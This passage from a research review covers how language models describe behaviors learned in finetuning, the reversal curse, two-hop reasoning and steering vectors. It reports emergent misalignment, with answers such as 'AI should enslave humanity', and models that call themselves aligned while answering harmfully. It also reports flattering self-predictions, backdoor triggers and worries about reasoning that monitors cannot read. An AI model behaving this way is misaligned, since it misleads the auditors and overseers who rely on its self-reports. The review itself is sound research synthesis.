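A model can also learn a behavior before it becomes able to report it. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on five sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models. All five learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report its new preferences accurately. In a separate run with that model, its choices matched the intended preferences at 0.82 after 1,000 training steps, while its reports matched its choices at only 0.25. By step 3,000 the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained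 it to report anything. A Gemma model of similar size also learned to report well but without the delay, which may therefore not be general.

### Models that rate themselves as harmful

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behavior that appears after training on a narrow bad behavior. In the standard case, a model finetuned to write insecure code starts to behave badly on subjects unrelated to code (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026). According to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary (2026), the finetuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a chosen set of unrelated questions, for example that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave none. Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that the effect disappears when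 the training data include a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a class on computer security. The model evidently learns something about why the assistant writes such code, as well as how to write it.

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether such models can detect changes in their own behavior. They finetuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 samples of insecure code. They then tried to reverse the misalignment by finetuning the models on correct answers or secure code.

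To measure harmfulness, they gave each model 320 provocative prompts, had another model grade ten answers to each, and kept the worst grade. For the self-ratings, the model chose between traits such as "harmless" and "harmful" or placed itself on a scale. In one variant it answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for a trait. Both measures run from 0 to 1 and started near zero. These are the averages over the three model sizes:

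| Latest training | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Then correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The self-ratings rose with harmfulness and fell again after corrective training. Across 15 models, self-rated and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. In the trivia results, however, corrective training removed most of the self-rated harm but well under half of the measured harm, a gap that matters for safety. The largest model recovered almost fully on both measures, so the gap comes mainly from the two smaller ones, which described themselves as nearly harmless when they were not.

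Whether a misaligned model describes itself as misaligned also depends on which narrow training made it so. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, finetuned copies of Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. They showed each copy descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled. The copies trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and extreme sports advice chose the misaligned system in 96% to 100% of trials. Those trained on insecure code, bad legal advice and bad security advice chose the aligned system every time. Yet when these three copies answered each question ten times, at least one answer was harmful for 65%, 92% and 97% of the questions, respectively.

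The copies that called themselves aligned still rated themselves as somewhat more misaligned than the original model rated itself (0.28 to 0.41, compared with 0.04). The code-trained models of Vaugrante and colleagues gave themselves similar ratings. A model can therefore rate itself as modestly more misaligned and still flatly deny being misaligned when it has to choose. An auditor who only asked the models to choose would have passed three badly misaligned models.

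### Everyday conduct

All of these studies first gave the model a new trait. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models about dispositions they already had. They ran nine behavioral tests on twelve model setups, including recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. One test measured, for each school or university subject, how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. They then asked the model to predict its rate for each subject and checked whether the predictions rose and fell with its actual behavior.

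When the models had only a description of the situation, the average correlation was just +0.04, partly because many answers were blanket denials. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, predicted that it would give in 0% of the time on every subject, so its predictions could not identify the subjects on which it gives in more often. When the researchers showed the models the exact test questions, the correlation rose to +0.24.

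The main control was to ask the same question about "capable AI agents in general". Each model's answers to this version predicted its behavior at +0.28, at least as well as its answers about itself did. The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted it better, at +0.35. Each model's self-predictions also fitted the other models' behavior almost as well as its own, at 0.25 compared with 0.27. The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was on tests of harmful behavior, where the models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

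Blandfort and Pawar conclude that these self-reports mostly express a general theory of how AI assistants behave, with a flattering bias. In some tests, the models found the same subjects hard, so there was little model-specific behavior to report. But in tests of whether agents follow company policies, most of the reliable variation was specific to each model, and self-reports barely captured it. When models could see the test questions, adding their self-predictions to predictions based on other models' behavior improved the results slightly. This may reflect a small signal specific to the model itself, though better reading of the questions could produce the same gain.

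### Whether the two findings conflict

The two findings rest on different comparisons, so they do not directly contradict each other. Vaugrante and colleagues compared models before and after a change in one broad trait. Blandfort and Pawar kept each model fixed and asked where it misbehaves most. A model could detect that it has become harmful and still be unable to report whether it gives in more often on law than on chemistry.

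But this difference does not explain all the results. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared whole models with one another on everyday traits, and there too self-reports barely tracked behavior. Human raters and an AI judge agreed fairly well (0.63) about which models were more guarded, meaning more cautious, but the models' own reports correlated with the human ratings at −0.14. Plunkett and colleagues, by contrast, asked for fine detail, and their models supplied it with moderate accuracy. So the accuracy of self-reports is related more closely to whether finetuning has just instilled the trait than to how broad the question is.

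Nobody has established why models can report a new trait more easily than their everyday conduct. One plausible reason is that narrow finetuning strongly changes a model's behavior in one direction and changes its self-description to match. A model that always gambles can also describe itself correctly in one word. Everyday conduct has many sources and varies by situation, and developers train assistants in how to talk about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models also absorb a shared picture of AI assistants from pretraining text and are not rewarded in training for keeping track of their own tendencies.

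The control used by Blandfort and Pawar would also be useful in the experiments on new traits. A model that calls itself harmful after finetuning might call every AI system harmful, and Vaugrante and colleagues asked their models only about themselves. The study with random preferences is less open to this objection because its 100 characters had different preferences, so no general answer could fit them all.

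Training models to report on themselves may reduce the gap, but the evidence is mixed. Plunkett and colleagues found that practice at reporting new preferences also improved reports of preferences the models already had. Blandfort and Pawar finetuned four models on records of their own behavior and found only narrow gains. The training also changed the behavior, so each model was partly describing how it had behaved before finetuning. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also reports gains from training, but attributes them to better prediction of behavior rather than special access to the model's inner workings.

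### From self-description to stored concepts

When a model correctly describes its own behavior, as the risk-taking model did, this suggests that training tied the behavior to a concept the model already had. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that finetuning often works like a single constant push toward a general concept.

A model's failure to describe a behavior is weak evidence that it lacks the behavior, or even that it lacks a concept of it. The Qwen model at step 1,000 chose well according to preferences it couldn't report, and backdoored models reliably respond to triggers they cannot name.

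A model's report can also be accurate without being caused by whatever drives the behavior. Atkinson and colleagues call a report faithful if it matches the behavior and grounded if the process it describes actually caused the report. For example, finetuning might make a model take risks and, separately, make it call itself a risk-taker. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have learned to describe themselves as misaligned separately from learning to behave that way. Atkinson and colleagues found that the weights used for choosing and for reporting overlapped more in models that reported accurately, but the overlap varied too much to establish that any single model's reports were grounded.

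These experiments all train a behavior and then test whether the model can describe it, whereas a developer who trains on documents needs the descriptions to produce the behavior. A model that calls itself honest after reading about an honest assistant has reached only the second of the six steps, self-description. Weckauff and colleagues report models that always identified with the aligned system while giving harmful answers, so a model's description of itself should not be treated as evidence of the later steps.

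## When do trained facts fail to combine or reverse?

A description can guide a model only if the model retrieves it in the situations where it applies. Researchers have documented two common retrieval failures. A model that learned a fact in one order often can't use it in the other, and a model that learned two related facts separately often can't combine them unless it writes out the link between them.

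### One fact, two directions

The reversal curse came up earlier as a reason why backdoored models cannot name their triggers. It got its name from *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023), a study by several of the researchers behind the Pangolin experiments. They finetuned GPT-3 on short sentences about invented people, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For thirty of these people, every training sentence put the name before the description. For another thirty, the description came first. Each fact appeared in thirty wordings, and the researchers then asked about it in both directions:

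| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

A model trained on text about Daphne Barrington could often answer what she directed, but it could not answer who directed "A Journey Through Time", a question that random guessing among thirty names would get right 3.3% of the time. At all four sizes of GPT-3, the correct name was no more probable than a random one, so the models had not learned the reverse direction even weakly.

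The models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt. When Berglund and colleagues put the sentence there and asked the reversed question, accuracy was 100% in nearly every case, even for the smallest model. Training on paraphrases, which had made the chatbot experiment work, did not help the models reverse facts learned in training. Neither did a larger dataset, or adding other people whom the training data described in both orders.

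GPT-4 shows a similar asymmetry on facts about real people. It correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but named the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data.

In another experiment, closer to the problem of teaching a model how to behave, the researchers trained Llama-1 models on instructions for answering particular questions. Some models read "Answer *question* with *answer*", and others read "Answer with *answer* when you see *question*", which means the same thing to a human reader. Both groups also trained on 1,000 questions followed by the prescribed answers, which should have taught them that the instructions applied to their own replies. The researchers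 then asked the 100 remaining questions, for which the models had read an instruction but seen no example. Models followed over 80% of the instructions that put the question first and under 7% of those that put the answer first, and the researchers attribute those few successes to chance.

### Why training works in one direction

Training a model on the sentence "Alice's husband is Bob" makes "Bob" more probable after "Alice's husband is", but it doesn't directly change the probability of "Alice" after "Bob's wife is". Berglund and colleagues suggest that the model's representation of Bob doesn't come to include the fact either, because each weight update improves only the current prediction, regardless of what the model might be asked later.

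Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, make this precise for a transformer with a single layer. (Transformers are the type of network behind nearly all current language models.) After a person s and a relation r, a candidate answer y receives the score

score(y) = ½ W[y, s] + ½ W[y, r],

where W[y, x] is a weight for how strongly the input x favors the output y. Learning that Alice's husband is Bob makes W[Bob, Alice] large. Naming Bob's wife requires a large W[Alice, Bob], which is a different weight. Ma and colleagues prove that after training on husbands alone, every possible wife gets the same score, so the model can only guess.

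Their remedy is to add sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which they call an identity bridge. These sentences contain no information about who married whom, but they make W[Alice, Alice] and W[Bob, Bob] large. In this setting, gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, tends to find solutions with a small nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of the weight matrix's singular values, and it tends to be low when a few patterns account for the whole matrix.

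A simplified case with one couple shows why that helps. Set the three trained weights to 1 and call the untrained weight, W[Alice, Bob], x. For x between 0 and 1, the nuclear norm is

√(5 − 2x + x²),

which falls from about 2.24 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 1. The matrix is simplest when it includes the reverse link, even though no training sentence states it. The full proof also covers the relation words, and it assumes that the model already represents "husband" and "wife" as opposites.

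The method also works to some extent in a real model. With bridge sentences, a pretrained model with 1 billion parameters answered 50% of reversed questions, compared with almost none without them.

Ma and colleagues also show that the bridge makes reversal equivalent to a standard problem in out-of-context reasoning. The model learns that Alice's husband is Bob and that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice, and has to conclude that Bob's wife is Alice. Similarly, a model that learns that John lives in Japan and speaks Japanese, and that Mike lives in Japan, might conclude that Mike speaks Japanese.

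### A repaired model may still store two facts

Most other fixes supply the missing direction more directly. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once normally and once in reverse order with names left intact. Changing the training objective can also work. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, whose training objective differs from Llama's, scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored 0%.

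Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, investigated what such fixes change inside a model. They hid parts of each training sentence and trained models to restore them. For example, a model might have to supply "Daphne Barrington" from the rest of the sentence. BERT, an older model designed to fill in blanks, then correctly answered 86.4% of reversed questions about the invented celebrities. Gemma 3 4B, trained with a version of the method adapted to next-token prediction, correctly answered 45.0%. When the researchers hid other words but never the name, both scores fell to 0%, so the models could recall a name from a description only if they had practiced doing so.

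The researchers then compared the models' internal states when answering a question in each direction. If a model stored a single fact that it could read either way, the two states should resemble each other more than they resemble the states for unrelated facts. In both models, they stayed far apart. A simple classifier also found no consistent change that turned a fact into its reverse. In Gemma, the change from a fact to its reverse looked like the change from that fact to an unrelated one. The classifier could detect only linear relationships, so a more complicated link might exist, but these tests suggest that the repaired models had stored two separate entries for each fact.

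*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) is consistent with this. It studies models that generate text by filling in blanks in any order, and proves for a one-layer version that learning to complete "____ is married to Bob" strengthens the same stored link that the model uses to complete "Bob is married to ____". In both sentences the model recalls Alice from Bob, even though the blank is in a different place. Recalling Bob from Alice still depends on another weight, as in Ma and colleagues' model.

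So a model that answers correctly in both directions may not have one concept behind both answers. Similarly, a model that can state how an assistant responds to its mistakes may have stored that statement separately from anything that affects how the model responds to its own mistakes.

### Combining two facts

Two-hop questions, whose answers require combining two separately learned facts, expose a further weakness. In the chatbot experiment, models did poorly when they had to link a company to its chatbot and the chatbot to its task. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested the same ability with plain facts. They finetuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented pairs of facts: Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked in which city Russ's spouse was born. The training data included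 two-hop questions with answers for 450 of the 693 pairs, so the models had practiced the format, and the researchers tested them on the other 243. Further tests with Llama 3 8B changed where the facts came from:

| Source of the two facts | Written reasoning | Two-hop accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | No | 0%, no better than chance |
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Yes | High |
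| Both invented, in the same training document | No | Above chance |
| Both invented, in the prompt | No | Above chance |
| First invented, second known from pretraining | No | About 20%, above chance |

The models that scored 0% had learned both facts and answered questions about each one almost perfectly. In the two open models, where the researchers could measure the probability of each answer, the correct city was no more likely than an answer taken from a different test question.

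When both facts appear in the same training document, a correct answer is weak evidence of reasoning. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that if Russ and Showing always appear together, the model can learn to connect them directly, without using Hay.

The last row is more convincing because it involves an invented person, whom no pretraining document could have connected to the answers. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favorite language or when it was released. The model knew the relevant real-world fact only about 65% of the time, so an accuracy of 20% means it combined the facts in roughly three of every ten cases where it could have. They conclude that models can combine facts as long as one comes from pretraining, but they tested only cases where the invented fact came first.

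The order in which the model's layers stored the two facts does not seem to fully explain its failure to combine them. A transformer processes each token through its layers in a fixed order, so if the model had stored the second fact in an earlier layer than the first, it would have passed the layer that held Hay's birthplace by the time it identified Hay. If this were the whole problem, the facts should have been in the right order about half the time. The researchers also forced the first facts into the lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, and accuracy remained at chance. They suspect that the model had learned to produce "Hay" as an answer but not to use Hay to look up another fact.

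Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained small transformers from scratch on abstract symbols. The models learned every fact by itself, but only some of the facts also appeared in two-hop questions during training. If the second fact had appeared in such questions, the models eventually learned to combine it even with a first fact that had appeared only by itself. If the second fact had appeared only by itself, their accuracy stayed near chance however long they trained.

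In these models, the lower layers correctly identified the middle entity, the counterpart of Hay, but the upper layers failed to look up the second fact. The lower layers already find the answer to a single-fact question, so the upper layers learn mainly to turn it into output.

This would also explain why a familiar second fact helped Llama. Pretraining text often refers indirectly to well-known things like Scala, so a model gets practice using facts about them as a second step. Llama had never used Hay's birthplace that way. The explanation is tentative because Zhang and colleagues' networks had only eight layers and were trained mostly on symbols.

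Their most effective fix was a looped architecture, which passes the model's internal state through the same layers a second time. The lookup mechanism in the lower layers can then retrieve the second fact. With this change, the models succeeded on every type of two-hop question.

### How far recent models have come

Models have become much better at combining facts they learned in pretraining. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died, and required them to answer immediately. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

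| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini come from prompts that included the numbers 1 to 300 after the question, which add no relevant information but give the model more tokens over which to compute. Without these numbers, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. Greenblatt could not turn off Gemini's reasoning and marked any answer that came with reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that Gemini sometimes reasoned without the service reporting it, which would have inflated its scores.

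OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can combine more facts than earlier models. For an informal test described in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani wrote 24 prompts and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. In one prompt, the model had to work out which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Astra answered correctly every time and Sol 30% of the time. When the prompt described Belgrade as the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube, Astra scored 70% and Sol 0%. When it also described the Danube as the longest river through Einstein's birthplace, Astra scored 20%. Subramani estimates Astra's limit at four or five hops and Sol's at two or three. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports a similar improvement on a lookup task with chains of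 up to ten hops, from 63% for GPT-5.5 to 100% for Astra.

Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra as a looped transformer. Subramani suspects that looping explains the improvement because it gives the model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers. Results from small networks are consistent with this, but nobody has published a test that separates the effect of looping from Astra's other advantages.

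The ability to combine facts seems to develop late in training. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) tested 64 models with up to 8 billion parameters on an easier task, with all the facts in the prompt. Three sentences stated people's birth years, and three more said that someone else was born in the same year as one of those people. The model then had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%. Even after a trillion tokens of training, only the 8-billion-parameter transformers clearly beat that, at about 50%, and most of their advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text. The same models could retrieve a directly stated birth year almost perfectly. Llama 3 8B, which had trained on far more text, did combine facts in the prompt in Balesni and colleagues' tests, so model size is not the only factor.

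A correct answer also doesn't prove that a model worked through each hop. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Layer-Order Inversion* that on longer chains, the final answer can often be read from a model's internal states before the intermediate answers can. They suggest that the model recalls many loosely related facts at once and then selects among them. This process is unreliable in the older models they studied. Even when Llama 3 8B could recall every fact separately, it failed 41% of two-hop questions and 59% of three-hop ones.

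Greenblatt and Subramani both used facts from pretraining, so their results do not show whether recent models can silently combine two facts that a developer added through finetuning.

### A rule without its cue

Developers who teach values through documents face the same problem, because a model that learned a rule with one cue may not recall it in a situation that never mentions the cue. Suppose a developer finetunes a model on documents about the "Marlow rule", which requires an assistant to tell a client about its own error before correcting it. Later, while updating a company's accounts, the model notices that a formula it wrote last week counts some refunds twice. Nobody has mentioned the Marlow rule or called the formula an error, so the model may not recall that it should tell the client first.

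The model might describe the rule perfectly when asked and still fix the spreadsheet formula without telling anyone. If the documents always start with the rule's name, the model has been trained to go from the name to the required conduct, but here it must go from a spreadsheet to the rule. In the experiment with reversed instructions, models followed almost none of the instructions that named the response before the situation, which suggests that this step can fail badly.

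A developer can write documents in the order the model will need them, starting with many different situations and ending with what the assistant does and why. The developer can also avoid making the model connect two invented facts. "The assistant follows the Marlow rule" and "the Marlow rule requires disclosure" form the kind of chain that scored 0% when both links came from finetuning. "The assistant is honest with clients about its errors" instead connects the assistant to a concept the model knows from pretraining, much as the experiments connected an invented person to a real programming language. This supports Forethought's idea that training might need to teach only a pointer to something the model already understands. The support is indirect, because the experiments tested facts about people and languages. Even the favorable combination worked only about 20% of the time.

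These failures probably matter more for specific rules than for general dispositions. A two-hop question has one right answer, which a model either finds or doesn't, but documents can make a model slightly more honest in many situations even if it doesn't recall any particular sentence. The documents about reward hacking had a small effect of this kind. A developer who wants a precise action in a rare situation has less reason to expect documents alone to produce it.

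### Can written reasoning supply the missing step?

Current models usually reason in writing before they act, and this repairs two-hop failures. In Balesni and colleagues' experiment, the models that scored 0% when answering immediately reached high accuracy when they could first write that Russ is married to Hay. Once the model has written "Hay", it can use the name like any other word in the prompt, so it can answer the question with two easy lookups. Allen-Zhu notes more generally that models struggle with even simple operations on stored knowledge unless they write the knowledge down first. The model with the faulty formula could likewise write that it has made an error affecting a client, recall what the Marlow rule requires, and report the error, and people monitoring the model could read each step.

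This is a good reply when something prompts the model to begin. Balesni and colleagues named Russ and asked about his spouse, so the question indicated which fact to recall first, and the models had practiced writing such steps for other pairs. The spreadsheet gives no such indication. A model that doesn't check whether any rule applies will reason fluently about the formula and never reach the rule. It could recite all its principles before each action, but someone would have to train it to do so, and this becomes impractical when there are many principles.

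Writing out the reasoning does not directly fix the reversal curse either. A model that cannot recall Daphne Barrington from the title of her film might list every director it knows and check each one, but that works only if the list includes her. Models also sometimes retrieve a rule, quote it, and then break it.

The reply also depends on models continuing to write out the steps that matter. Recent models have less and less need to write out steps when they reason with facts from pretraining, and Fortune reports that several AI safety experts worry that other companies will copy and extend Astra's looped design until no one can follow a model's reasoning. A model might then be able to combine facts from pretraining about how AI systems are tested without writing anything down, yet still need written steps to apply a rule that its developer added later. No experiment has compared these two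 abilities in the same model, and Balesni and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about dangerous reasoning from trivia questions. But a developer who relies on written reasoning to help a model recall a planted rule should test whether the model writes that reasoning in situations where nothing mentions the rule.

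## What changes inside the network?

Finetuning a model on examples of a behavior often shifts its internal state in one fixed direction, almost regardless of the input text. The same shift can affect both the model's choices and its self-description, which would explain why a model trained on risky choices also calls itself risk-loving. Facts that a model learns from statements seem to work differently. The model stores each fact so that particular words trigger its recall, and it can use the fact only through mechanisms that earlier training has built. Behavior learned from a description may involve both processes, but none of the studies below looked inside a model that had learned its behavior that way.

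### Adapters and steering vectors

A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, called an activation vector, and updates this vector layer by layer, largely by multiplying it by matrices of weights. LoRA, the form of finetuning in most of these studies, leaves a weight matrix W as it is and trains a small addition, called an adapter. For an input vector x, the output becomes

h = Wx + (α/r)BAx,

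where A has r rows, B has r columns, and the constant α sets the size of the addition. The number r is the adapter's rank. At rank one, A is a single row a and B is a single column b. Leaving out the constant, the adapter adds

(a·x)b.

Since a·x is a single number, a determines how strongly the adapter acts on an input, and b determines the direction of its output. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, a rank-one adapter has 8,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16 million in W.

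A steering vector v is simpler still. Researchers add it to the activations directly,

h′ = h + cv,

with the same strength c for every input. A rank-one adapter therefore acts like a steering vector whenever a·x hardly changes from one input to the next. Suppose three inputs share a large first entry and differ in the second:

| Input x | a·x if a = (0.5, 0.1) | a·x if a = (0.1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
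| (4, 1) | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| (4, −1) | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| (4, 2) | 2.2 | 1.4 |

With the first choice of a, the adapter always adds about 2b. If b is (3, −1), that is close to (6, −2), so training has in effect added one fixed vector. With the second choice, the strength depends on the input, and the adapter does almost nothing to the middle input. An adapter of higher rank adds up several such terms, so *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes LoRA as a form of conditional steering. It takes an experiment to find out whether LoRA has learned to add a constant vector or one that depends on the input.

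### A constant push toward a concept

Wang and colleagues finetuned Gemma 3 12B on four of the tasks described earlier: consistently risky or cautious choices, risky choices that depend on a trigger, hidden cities, and unnamed functions. The adapters had rank 64, so they could have added vectors in many directions. For every task except the one with the trigger, the researchers recorded the vectors the adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson. Nearly all of these vectors lay along a single line.

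That comparison ignores the vectors' length and sign, so it shows that they lie along a single direction but not that their strength is constant. Wang and colleagues therefore extracted the direction, fixed its strength at the average, and added it to the original model. For the function 3x + 2, this let the model describe the function, though less reliably than with the adapter. They also trained steering vectors from scratch on the same examples. For risk, cities and functions, these did at least as well as the adapters on questions unlike the training data, such as which real city a codename stands for.

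The trained vector was constant, but the researchers added it only at certain positions. In the risk task, they added it at the last token before the model's answer. In the city and function tasks, they added it only at the codename, a position they had chosen in advance.

The direction for caution is partly interpretable. The ten words most strongly associated with it included "lowering", "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages, but also the seemingly unrelated "clarinet". The same method gave nothing meaningful for Tokyo. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the pretrained model already represents concepts such as caution and uses them in many tasks, so training only has to push the activations toward an existing representation.

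However, their learned vectors had little in common with the difference between the model's activations for "London" and for the codename, which a vector should resemble if it simply turned the codename into London. Repeated training runs on the same function also gave considerably different vectors. Perhaps several directions can set off the same later computation. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) offers some support for this from vectors that control whether a model refuses requests. Vectors made by different methods worked through interchangeable circuits when added at the same layer. A successful steering vector is therefore good evidence that a concept is easy to activate, but weaker evidence about how the model represents it.

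### One direction is enough for self-description

Bozoukov and colleagues made the adapter as small as possible, with rank one and in a single layer. They also tried replacing it with a steering vector, either extracted from the adapter or trained directly on the examples. These are the shares of answers that correctly described the trained behavior:

| Trained behavior | Adapters in all layers | One rank-one adapter | Extracted vector | Trained vector |
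|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 82% | 85% | 76% | 87% |
| Steering to "ring" | 72% | 66% | 64% | 66% |
| Steering to "spring" | 68% | 56% | 53% | 61% |

A rank-one adapter can only add multiples of one vector, b, so its success shows that one direction is enough. The trained vectors are added at a fixed strength, and their success shows that the strength doesn't need to vary either. The training examples contained no self-descriptions, yet a single vector trained on them made the model describe itself correctly.

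The direction was specific to the trained behavior rather than a general one for self-knowledge. When the researchers finetuned a Qwen model separately on risky choices and on insecure code, the directions for the two behaviors were nearly unrelated. After they removed the code directions from the risk vectors, at least 92% of the model's self-descriptions about risk were still correct. We would expect this if each kind of training pushes the model toward a particular concept and the model's answers about itself reflect that concept.

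A model can give such answers without noticing that anything about it has changed. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) separates the two abilities by adding a steering vector for a concept such as bread, then asking the model whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. The model can name the concept by simply reading out what the researchers added. Detecting the injection depends on a largely separate circuit, which is absent from base models and emerges with preference training such as DPO. A model that calls itself risk-loving may need only the readout. In that case, the push would cause both the behavior and the report, without the model observing its own behavior.

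### What a push can activate

A push toward an existing concept should work best for things the model can already do. *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) tested this in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. When a transformer writes an answer, it uses stored representations of the earlier tokens, called the KV cache. The researchers had a finetuned model process the prompt and the original model write the answer using the resulting cache, and they also did the reverse.

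Conventions such as answering in German mostly carried over to the original model, and dispositions such as misalignment carried over to a substantial degree. New skills, such as converting Hungarian spelling into sounds, mostly did not. For example, Qwen2.5 gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time after finetuning on bad medical advice. The original model never gave misaligned answers by itself, but it gave them 4.8% of the time when it used the finetuned model's stored representations throughout.

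Much of the effect came from a few tokens that were identical in every training example, such as those that mark the start of the assistant's turn. Loos and Eberle suggest that LoRA can act like steering at these positions, activating behavior the original model could already produce. However, the finetuned models relied less on the stored representations when trained with higher learning rates or with all weights free to change. The change inside the network may therefore be simple partly because the finetuning was light, and training a whole model on millions of documents could produce a more complicated one.

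### How a model stores and uses a stated fact

In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) finetuned OLMo-7B, an open model, on sentences such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and then asked it what language people in John Doe's city speak. In their account, one group of components processes the name, a second group holds the new link from John Doe to Tokyo, and a third turns Tokyo into Japanese. Finetuning needs to change only the second group, because the other two already exist.

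The new fact can also come second. If the model learns that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo and has to name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple, it must first recall Tokyo from pretraining. Feng and colleagues froze different layers during finetuning and measured the average position of the correct answer in the model's ranking of the options, where 0 is best:

| Layers frozen | New fact comes first | New fact comes second |
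|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no finetuning) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model recalled the facts perfectly as long as some layers could change during training. But freezing the early layers ruined its ability to use a fact as the first step in two-step reasoning, and freezing the late layers ruined its ability to use one as the second. Two models can therefore pass the same recall test and differ greatly in what they can do with the fact.

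Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, found where in a sentence a model retrieves a fact learned in finetuning. They finetuned models on which actors had appeared together in invented movies, then ran the original model with the finetuned weights switched in only at chosen tokens. Using the finetuned weights at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer recovered nearly all of the finetuned performance, while using them everywhere except those two places recovered almost none. The model thus needs the name to retrieve the fact, whereas the push that Wang and colleagues found lay along the same line even in a passage about Nelson.

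A new fact is useful only if other components of the model can read it. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model learns these components when it is trained on a consequence of a fact it has already learned. They invented two relations, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger", and trained copies of a model on the same sentences in different orders. Each copy then learned new "dax" facts about other people. Copies trained on the original facts before their implications, or on both mixed together, were much better at inferring the new "wug" facts than a copy trained on all the implications first.

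The ability could also be transferred to another model. The researchers took the weight changes from learning the implications and added them to a model trained on different "dax" facts. The average rank of those facts' implications improved from 9.13 to 1.13. This might explain why demonstrations for three chatbots helped GPT-3 act on the descriptions of others. The demonstrations could have taught it how to turn a description into a reply, though nobody has checked this inside a model.

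How facts are presented in the original training matters too. In an earlier experiment by Allen-Zhu, a model memorized biographies almost perfectly but could not answer questions about people whose biographies had appeared in training without accompanying questions. Varying the biographies' wording during pretraining fixed much of this problem, as paraphrases did in the chatbot experiment.

*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) identifies a property that predicts which existing knowledge a model can build on. For the relation between places and continents, the researchers assigned each continent an arbitrary animal, taught the model the animals for some places, and tested it on others. If the model learns that Paris goes with the crab, it should also give Munich the crab, because both cities are in Europe, even though nobody told it that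 the animals stand for continents.

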